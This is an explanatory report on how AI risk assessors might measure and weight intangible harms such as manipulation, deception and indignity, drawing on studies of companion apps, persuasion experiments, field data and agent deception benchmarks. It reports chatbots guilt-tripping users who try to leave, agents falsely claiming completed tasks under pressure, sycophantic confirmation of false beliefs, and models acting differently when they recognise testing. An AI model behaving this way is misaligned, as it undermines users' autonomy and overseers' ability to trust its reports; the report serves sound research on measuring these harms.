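# Quantifying intangible harms such as manipulation and indignity in AI risk assessment

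## What intangible harm is and how risk is calculated

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system may cause, how often and how severely. Most methods combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. After a crash or a fraudulent payment, an assessor can judge severity from a hospital record or a bank statement. Deception, manipulation and humiliation often leave no such record, but developers and regulators now want them assessed too.

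Suppose a person who lives alone talks most evenings to an AI companion, a chatbot that its maker markets as a friend or partner. One night the user types that it is time to log off, and the chatbot replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The user feels bad and stays another twenty minutes. The user loses no money and suffers no injury, but a risk assessor must still decide what to write in the severity column.

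The reply above is a real one from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), for which the researchers had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used guilt, neediness or some other emotional tactic to delay the exit. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none in 200, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes as a sign that such farewells are a design choice. In a later experiment with 1,161 adults, people who received the message above stayed for 42 seconds on average after saying goodbye, against 16 seconds for people who received a polite farewell. Neither enjoyment nor the guilt that participants reported explained the difference, but these were paid strangers in a single short chat, and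 a lonely user with months of history may well react differently. The study measures how often such messages occur and how they affect behaviour, but not how bad one message is.

### Tangible and intangible harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws the distinction between tangible and intangible harm that many assessors start from. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. A third party can observe it, verify it afterwards and say with certainty whether it occurred. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly, or has no material or physical effect. The paper gives the example of a child who sees a violent video. An onlooker can see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child never cried.

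That definition combines two tests, observability and material effect, which can give different results. A slow internal bleed, for example, is hard to observe but physical. Material effect is the more consistent test, and by that test intangible harm is harm with no direct physical, material or financial effect. The word "direct" matters because intangible harm can lead to tangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase mention psychological harm that leads to medical treatment, which the person then has to pay for. The bill is a tangible harm, but it does not measure the intangible suffering that came before it.

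People also agree less about intangible harm than about tangible harm. When CSET's annotators coded about 100 AI incidents, they disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so missed the match. Some readers will see this as an inconvenience, others as distressing to the referee or the fans. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that distinguishing tangible from intangible impacts is harder than it looks.

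The lonely user's evening would be hard to classify even under CSET's own scheme. Hoffmann and Frase adapted a version of the scheme for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. That version records three intangible harms: detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase left psychological harm to possible later editions and the measurement of severity to future work. Later scoring rubrics are attempts to measure severity.

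### Deception, manipulation and dignitary harm

Deception means deliberately causing a person to hold a false belief. The traditional definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, adds that the deceiver must know or believe that the belief is false. A chatbot deceives a patient if it passes itself off as a human nurse and the patient believes it. If the patient sees through the claim, the chatbot has only attempted to deceive. True statements can also deceive. For example, someone with a doctorate in history might book a hotel room as "Dr." in order to pass for a physician. An assessor who only checks whether a model's statements are accurate will therefore miss some deception.

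The requirement of intent is hard to apply to software, because it is unclear what a language model intends, if anything. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition by Park and co-workers that avoids this problem. It defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so an observer can apply it to a pattern of outputs.

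Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias, stirring up an emotion that does not fit the situation, or misrepresenting the facts. El-Sayed and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They concede that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

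Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and the disagreement affects what an assessor counts as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some accounts require the influence to be hidden. Others describe manipulation as trickery that leaves a person with a faulty belief or emotion, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. A guilt trip is seldom hidden. When a chatbot writes "please don't leave," the user knows what the message is meant to achieve. Assessors whose coding guide requires covert influence would therefore not count the message, while those whose guide is based on trickery or pressure would, and the two groups would report different frequencies for the same app.

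Dignitary harm is the wrong of being treated as less than a person owed respect, whether or not distress or loss follows. The term comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. In *Re-Imagining the Dignitary Torts*, Sugarman and Boucher (2019) argue that defamation, invasion of privacy, false imprisonment, offensive touching and several other separate torts are all essentially affronts to dignity. A standard illustration is *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, which Gregory Keating retells in a 2018 review for the law journal Jotwell. A white maître d' snatched a plate from a Black patron's hand while ejecting him from the restaurant because of his race. Snatching the plate did the patron no physical harm, but it expressed contempt and a claim to superior status.

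An AI example is the risk model the Dutch tax authority used to look for childcare benefit fraud. It wrongly flagged thousands of families and treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. The resulting debts were tangible harm. Marking someone as a suspect because of their nationality was a dignitary harm, even if the family never lost a payment.

Lawyers can list wrongs against dignity but do not agree on what dignity is. Abraham and White, in *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts*, find that courts and scholars have used the term as little more than a label. They distinguish dignity as social rank from dignity as the equal worth of every person. An assessor scoring indignity faces the same vagueness, because a scale for lost social rank may rank the same cases differently from a scale for denied equality.

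### The wrong, the distress and the later loss

Assessors can easily confuse three things that might go in the severity column for the lonely user. The first is the wrong itself, that the app pressured the user to stay after they decided to leave. The second is the guilt or irritation the user felt. The third is any later material loss, such as a therapy bill or a job lost through lack of sleep. Any of these can occur without the others.

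The farewell experiments show that lost time and resentment can diverge widely. The message that held people longest, for 98 seconds on average, was a mild one in which the chatbot had "one more thing" to say before the user left. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the messages to a new sample of 1,137 adults, people rated this one as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app, warn others or think the company deserved a lawsuit. A message in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm held people for only 63 seconds but provoked a clear rise on all of those measures. An assessor would therefore rank the arm-grabbing message far above the mild one if judging severity by resentment, but below it if judging by lost time.

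People disagree about whether the wrong itself counts as a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation sometimes benefits its target, as when a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that opens up a career, and that it can still seem wrong to some degree. Someone who thinks a harm must leave a person worse off could agree and still score the harm of the manipulation itself as zero.

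El-Sayed and colleagues take the other side. They distinguish process harm from outcome harm, a distinction that now shapes how developers test for manipulation. Process harm is the harm of being subjected to manipulation, even when it fails or does no further damage. It injures the person's autonomy, their ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when manipulation changes a belief or action against the person's interests. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still cause damage. For example, sound advice about diet may set off an eating disorder.

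In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but involves outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does and that change is bad for them. In the companion case, the behaviour did change, by twenty minutes, but it is harder to establish whether the change was bad. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reviews research on users who gain emotional support from companions, as well as a longitudinal experiment in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. No one can determine how much of such a decline is due to a single goodbye.

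The choice between outcome harm and process harm has practical consequences. The EU's AI Act applies an outcome test, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Before release, however, a developer can observe what a model does far more reliably than what later happens to its users. Akbulut and colleagues give this as one reason to assess process harm too.

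### The expected-risk formula

A harm is something that has happened, and a risk is the possibility that it will. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, draw the line in this way and describe risk in terms of likelihood and severity. The standard formula multiplies the two for each possible event and adds up the results:

Risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here p is the probability of an event and s is its severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a companion app exposes each user to two risks. In a given year, a data breach has a probability of 0.001 and costs the victim $2,000, while a billing error has a probability of 0.2 and costs $15. The expected loss is (0.001 × 2,000) + (0.2 × 15) = 2 + 3, or $5 per user per year. The billing error contributes more to the total, even though a single breach costs over a hundred times as much.

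The app's guilt trips can be added to this total. A user who says goodbye 200 times a year, to an app that answers 37.4% of goodbyes manipulatively, will receive about 75 such replies. (For repeated events, the expected number replaces the probability.) If the assessor sets severity at zero, the total stays at $5, however often the app does it. At ten cents a reply, manipulation adds about $7.50 and becomes the largest item in the account. At one dollar, it adds about $75, far more than everything else combined. The frequency is the same in each case, so the conclusion depends entirely on the severity weight, which is how bad the assessor judges one instance to be compared with other harms. Simple multiplication also assumes that the seventy-fifth guilt trip is as bad as the first, but users might grow used to them, or the effect might build up.

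### Why ranks cannot stand in for weights

Many assessors score severity from 1 to 5 instead of putting a monetary value on harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual tool, a risk matrix. In its example, likelihood runs from 1 (a chance below 1%) to 5 (above 90%), and severity from 1 (mild inconvenience) to 5 (a death, or financial damage above $10 million). The assessor multiplies the two scores and deals with the highest-scoring risks first.

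Such severity scores form an ordinal scale, which ranks harms but does not measure how much worse one is than another. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. On a cardinal scale, such as weight or money, the differences or ratios between values have meaning, so an assessor can add them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, follows the psychologist S. S. Stevens in holding that addition and multiplication are undefined for ranks. Replacing words such as "moderate" and "likely" with numbers makes multiplying them look valid, but the numbers are still only names for the classes.

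An example shows the fault. Only the order of the labels matters, so 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 describes the five levels as well as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. System A might be a companion app that guilt-trips users nearly every time they say goodbye, and system B a health chatbot that occasionally talks someone out of seeing a doctor.

| System | Likelihood score | Severity level | Product with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Product with labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
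|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guilt at goodbye | 5 | second of five | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| B: bad health advice | 2 | fourth of five | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 |

Under the usual labels, A is the greater risk, but under the other set B is, although neither system has changed. The ranking also reverses if the scores are added, with A ahead 7 to 6 under the usual labels and B ahead 10 to 7 under the other set. Replacing the likelihood scores with real probabilities doesn't prevent the reversal. If the probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, the products are 1.8 and 1.2 under the usual labels, and 1.8 and 2.4 under the other set. Calculating expected risk requires a cardinal severity scale on which zero means no harm.

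Krisper repeats an example from earlier critics of risk matrices, in which a matrix ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard rates the first a medium risk and the second a high one, even though the first releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Manipulation by chatbots is often like the ounce leak, slight in each instance but very frequent. Weighing the spilled fuel reveals the mistake, but guilt can't be weighed, so a reversed ranking could go unnoticed.

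Krisper concludes that assessors should give up ordinal matrices and estimate real quantities, with ranges to show their uncertainty. Vei and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite for AI. They argue that numerical scores for AI harms are frequently arbitrary, that agreement on them is almost impossible when harms range from mental distress to reputational damage, and that an honest ranking is safer than a false measurement. Their caution is reasonable when assessors are deciding which kinds of harm to look at first. But a company cannot use a ranking to work out how many guilt trips are as harmful as one billing error, or whether a fix is worth its cost, and assessors face those questions whenever money or staff are limited.

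Answering these questions requires severity weights. These could come from court awards for distress and indignity, statutory sums and compensation schemes, legal rules about which intangible injuries count, surveys of what people would pay to avoid a harm or accept as compensation for it, or the weights that researchers on health, crime and wellbeing already use.

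## Measuring how often AI systems manipulate and deceive

A severity weight is of little use unless the assessor knows how many instances to multiply it by. For example, the assessor would need to estimate how many guilt-tripping messages people receive from a companion app in a year and, if the assessment also counts later harm, how many of those messages lead to it.

Researchers measure two quantities. Propensity is how often a model produces manipulative or deceptive behaviour. Efficacy is how far that behaviour changes what people believe or do. An assessor who counts process harm, the harm in being subjected to manipulation at all, needs only propensity. Outcome harm takes a longer chain:

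Instances per year = conversations × share that give an occasion for manipulation × rate per occasion

Outcome harms per year = instances × share that change a belief or action × share of those changes that are bad for the person

The last factor is the hardest to observe, partly because experimenters cannot ethically let volunteers come to real harm.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy for one model, Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms, with 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

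Each participant first marked a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a measure such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they chose how to split a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they rated their preference between two invented supplements, one stronger but with more drawbacks. They then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, turned over "flip cards" with short written arguments. Both the model and the cards promoted one side.

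Afterwards, participants marked the scale again and were invited to take two actions. The first was free, such as signing a petition or talking to a financial or health adviser. The second was one that participants believed involved real money. They could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their chosen portfolio, or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement.

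About a third of the participants saw the cards. The rest talked to a model with a covert goal, under one of two conditions. Under "explicit steering", the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

A second language model then graded the transcripts for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, and casting doubt on the participant's own perception. The researchers had checked this grader only on policy conversations, so the cue rates cover only those. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals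 to fear, maligning an out-group, and appeals to guilt.

Both figures come from models given a hidden goal, so they don't describe an ordinary assistant. The closest estimate for one comes from a side experiment in which a language model played the participant. When the researchers told Gemini only to help this simulated person decide, 1.9% of responses contained a cue. But under the two kinds of steering, the simulated conversations produced rates of 64.5% and 22.3%, more than double those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants converse differently. The researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no person would read the output. Rates from simulated users may therefore poorly predict rates among real ones.

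These rates are per response, and a conversation has several responses. If cues occurred at random, a five-response conversation would have a 37% chance (1 − 0.912⁵) of containing at least one under non-explicit steering, and an 84% chance under explicit steering. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Even so, an assessor who treated 8.8% as the share of people exposed could greatly underestimate exposure.

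### Effects on belief and behaviour

The study reports efficacy as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 644 explicitly steered participants already leaned the model's way or were neutral. Of these, 316 came to hold their view much more strongly, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.96. Among comparable card readers, 99 of 588 did, so the odds were 99/489, or 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 4.76. The outcome was about 2.9 times as likely among the steered participants (49% compared with 17%), not 4.76 times, and the figure a risk calculation can use is the difference of 32 percentage points.

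The table gives the odds ratios relative to flip cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. "Strengthened" means the person moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and "flipped" means they crossed to the model's side. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1, the value for no difference.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
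|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Free action | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Action with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model changed people's beliefs more readily than their actions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's public summary, describes the AI as least effective on health. That ranking is largely due to the cards used for comparison. In health, 58% of card readers strengthened their view, compared with 17% in finance, perhaps because the health cards looked like reviews from other users. Among explicitly steered participants, the share who strengthened their view was higher in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less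 knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety guardrails made its arguments duller.

Differences between countries are harder to interpret because the researchers pooled all the conditions, including the cards. The comparison therefore shows how readily people responded to one-sided information of any kind, not how vulnerable they were to AI in particular. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, although their beliefs on both strengthened less often. Between the UK and the US, 7 of 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. (The paper's text gives 9 of 14, but its table of results lists 12 comparisons.) American participants strengthened their policy views and donated more often than British ones. An efficacy figure from one country therefore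 needs checking before anyone applies it to another.

### More manipulation did not reliably mean more effect

On policy, explicit steering produced cues more than three times as often as non-explicit steering, but beliefs strengthened in 56% of participants in one group and 55% in the other. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups. Across all three subjects, explicit steering did significantly better on 3 of 12 outcomes. All three were changes of belief in finance or health, where no one had counted the cues.

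Individual cues had mixed associations with belief change. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with action. These are only correlations. For instance, a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it wasn't.

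More basically, the efficacy measure also captures honest persuasion. It counts everyone who changed their mind or acted, whether a sound argument or a scare moved them, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". Over 90% of the responses under non-explicit steering contained none of the eight cues, so ordinary argument probably produced much of the effect. Separating the two would require another group, in which the model argued just as hard for the same side but used no cues. Without that group, an assessor who multiplies these effects by a severity weight for manipulation will also count the model's honest arguments as harm.

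Participants who changed their minds were also not necessarily worse off. The researchers assigned the direction of the push at random, and moving savings into the steadier fund might suit some participants but not others. King cautions that behaviour in this laboratory setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### Evidence from products in use

The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues also relied on a simulated user, but it tested live commercial products with no steering by the researchers. Two people coded each reply by hand, and the average of 37.4% across five apps conceals a wide spread:

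| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth suggested that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned.

These rates are per goodbye, and most conversations end without one. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for farewells and found them in 11.5% of those on the wellbeing app Flourish, 11.8% of those in an earlier week-long study of loneliness, and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50% among some of the longest. The heaviest users may therefore be the most exposed to guilt trips when they say goodbye.

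Their experiment also shows that measuring efficacy by counting messages can mislead, because repeated goodbyes count as engagement. People who saw the "one more thing" message then sent 3.60 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a polite goodbye. But when the researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative farewell, they found that 75.4% of the participants had repeated that they were leaving, and that many were just being polite.

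For general-purpose assistants, the largest field study is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Anthropic and outside researchers. The researchers had Claude models grade 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using a tool that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. The models graded conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

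Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs of actual harm were also rare. In 0.048% of conversations, the user had visibly adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In another 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues regard these as lower bounds because people who later regret something seldom return to tell the chatbot.

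A search for the eight cues would miss much of this behaviour. It usually took the form of flattery and agreement, with Claude confirming suspicions that users had asked it to confirm. Outright fabrication was rare. Users also tended to like the behaviour, giving a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential and to those in which a user had visibly adopted a distorted belief. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these cases.

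The risk also varied by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in a product that people use mainly for personal advice.

### Deception under test conditions

Deception is easier to test in the laboratory, because researchers can fix the facts and check what a model reports about them. The benchmark *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks as AI agents, which use tools and carry out work in several steps. In a typical case, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the agent deceives if it claims to have downloaded the file.

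Every task had a neutral version with routine instructions and an induced version that added a reason or opportunity to deceive: a threat, a reward, weak checking, or a conflict between honesty and another goal. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model deceived, first in the neutral version and then in the induced one.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
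| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 4.5 → 45.5 | 11.1 → 27.3 | 5.5 → 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1 → 36.2 | 22.2 → 68.1 | 53.1 → 78.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1 → 66.6 | 13.2 → 28.0 | 54.7 → 97.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
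| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1 → 78.4 | 7.2 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 98.5 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |

Every model deceived more often in the induced version than in the neutral one on every type of task, and the models' ranking changed. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate in the neutral version and the highest in the induced one. More inducements did not always produce more deception. When the researchers combined all four kinds for Claude Opus 5 on tool-use tasks, its deception rate fell from 58.7% with a single inducement to 19.3%, and it refused the task far more often, perhaps because the pressure was so obvious.

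An assessor cannot put either column straight into the risk formula, because the right rate depends on how often real work resembles the induced version. If 1% of an agent's long tasks resemble it, GPT 5.6-Sol's overall rate is (0.01 × 47.8) + (0.99 × 1.5), or about 2%. If 20% do, the rate is nearly 11%. Xu and colleagues do not estimate that share. Their tasks also involve no real recipient who might believe the false report, so the tasks measure attempted deception by the definition used here.

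In September 2026, Anthropic stated that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 in real use had found no long-horizon strategic deception. In the same document, the company described the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to by a system prompt. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns long-running schemes and the second concerns compliance with an instruction to mislead.

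Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's audits of the newer Mythos 5.2, that recognition appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that, assessors will not know whether to adjust the rates found in testing up or down.

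### When the grader is wrong

Except for the companion-app audit, all these rates come from a language model reading transcripts, and its mistakes carry through to the result:

Observed rate = (true rate × detection rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

When the behaviour is rare, nearly every transcript is clean, so false alarms can make up much of the total even if the false-alarm rate is low. Akbulut and colleagues' grader found 93.8% of the cues in a validation set of clear examples, and 92.8% of its positive calls were right. Its overall accuracy was 94.8%. If all three figures describe one pooled set, they imply a false-alarm rate of about 4.6%. Correcting for missed cues and false alarms lowers a measured rate of 30.3% only slightly, to 28.8%, but lowers one of 8.8% to 4.7%. The correction is rough because real conversations are less clear-cut than the validation examples.

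On a second set, made up mostly of borderline cases, the grader was only 57.3% accurate. In a small sample, the experts and lay raters who checked it agreed with each other slightly less often than expected by chance, and the experts agreed with the grader only slightly more often than chance. A formula cannot correct the measured rate when people disagree about what should count.

The same arithmetic affects the other studies. Xu and colleagues' grader matched the majority of human raters on 97 of 100 cases. That is accurate enough to measure a rate of 47.8%, but a 3% error is larger than any of GPT 5.6-Sol's neutral rates. For Claude conversations, the rate of 0.076% is 76 in every 100,000. A grader that wrongly marked just 1 clean conversation in 2,000 as severe would produce about 50 of those 76 by mistake. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their grader's ratings fell within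 one severity level of a human's, but a moderate case wrongly marked as severe would still pass that check. Their initial screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which is an error in the other direction. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise.

### From a rate to a yearly count

Even a low rate produces many cases when a product is widely used. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of those conversations would involve severe potential for false beliefs, or 27.7 million a year. If 50 in every 76 were false alarms, as in the example above, the yearly total would be 9.5 million.

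The published confidence intervals do not cover that kind of error. For beliefs that users had visibly adopted, the interval of 0.045% to 0.052% works out to 16.4 to 19.0 million conversations a year. This range is narrow because the sample was huge, but it reflects only sampling error. It does not account for the grader's mistakes, or for how the rate for Claude in late 2025 might differ from the rate for another company's chatbot or for Claude now.

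For a companion app, the calculation must also include how often users say goodbye. Suppose an app has a million conversations a day. If 11.5% include a goodbye and the app answers 13.5% of goodbyes manipulatively, as Chai did, users will receive about 5.7 million manipulative farewells a year. If 23.2% include a goodbye, as on Cleverbot, and the app answers 59% of them manipulatively, as PolyBuzz did, users will receive about 50 million. An estimate for an app that no one has audited would have to span most of that range.

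Even an exact count of instances would not show how they are distributed across people. Fifty million farewells could mean one each for 50 million users or a thousand each for 50,000, which matters if repetition changes how bad each one is. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they could not distinguish these cases.

These measures also don't capture how bad each instance is. An unweighted count in effect treats all instances as equally bad. One appeal to guilt counts as much as an attempt to make someone doubt their own perception, and a false claim about a download counts as much as a false report on a clinical trial. Sharma and colleagues do grade conversations from mild to severe, but their scale is ordinal, and its top level for false beliefs includes both confirming a delusion and supplying fabricated information. If a companion app with the average mix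 of tactics stopped telling users that they were leaving too soon, its count of manipulative farewells would fall by about a third, even if its chatbot still described grabbing them by the arm.

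## How AI risk assessments score severity today

Assessors mostly rate the severity of harms on scales with a few levels. The scales used in an incident tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and in a large expert survey are both based on CSET's list of tangible and intangible harms. Lawmakers and developers have added their own tests and thresholds.

### Rating incidents one at a time

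MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database across 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Ten of the categories come from the CSET list. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker can now rate the psychological harm when a chatbot makes a lonely user feel guilty, or the epistemic harm when it convinces a user of a falsehood.

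In a system that Arcola AI built and runs, a language model reads the reports of each incident and assigns a level in every category. According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That agreement may be low for intangible harms, since CSET's human annotators often disagreed about whether such a harm had occurred.

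Two features of the scale make it a poor fit for slight but frequent harms. "Negligible" covers both very small harms and no reported harm of that type, so the lowest level cannot serve as a true zero. The scale also rates each incident separately and leaves out diffuse harms that build up across many events. MIT's example is the displacement of workers, and another would be millions of chatbot messages that guilt-trip users for saying goodbye.

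Such farewells may never enter the database, because it relies on people sending in reports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the database in June 2026. Of these, 567 fell under malicious actors and only 42 under human-computer interaction, the category for emotional dependence on chatbots and loss of autonomy.

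### The exchange rates inside a severity rubric

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no further measures.

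A rubric with ten areas of harm defined the levels. The table shortens four of its columns.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most limited restrictions | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
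| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Abolition of rights, up to a global catastrophe | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

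Each row implies exchange rates between harms. If everything on level 3 is equally bad, then 99 casualties, a loss of $100 million and a breach of a million people's data are roughly equivalent. That is about $1 million per casualty and $100 per person whose data leaks, or one casualty for every 10,000 people in the breach. Anyone who uses the rubric to compare risks is applying something like these rates, although Saeri and colleagues do not propose them.

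The rates also change from row to row. At the top of level 4, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion. That is $10,000 per death, a hundredth of the rate one level down. At the bottom of level 5, the rate is $100,000 per death. The implied price of leaked data falls from $1,000 per person at the top of level 2 to $100 at the top of level 3.

Rights violations are harder to assign to a level, because levels 2 and 3 both refer to thousands of people and differ mainly in their adjectives. A separate column for differential treatment, not shown in the table, gives no number of people and puts "systemic" discrimination on level 2 and "institutionalized" discrimination on level 3. The Dutch childcare benefit scandal could be described by either word, but in the financial column the two levels differ by a factor of 100. Psychological harm and indignity have no column of their own.

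Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors on a level may not be equivalent. For example, they suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million deaths listed at the same level. Experts may also have focused on whichever area was easiest to quantify, such as money. After testing the scale with six experts, the researchers raised the financial floor for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. They think agreeing on better anchors would require a separate Delphi study.

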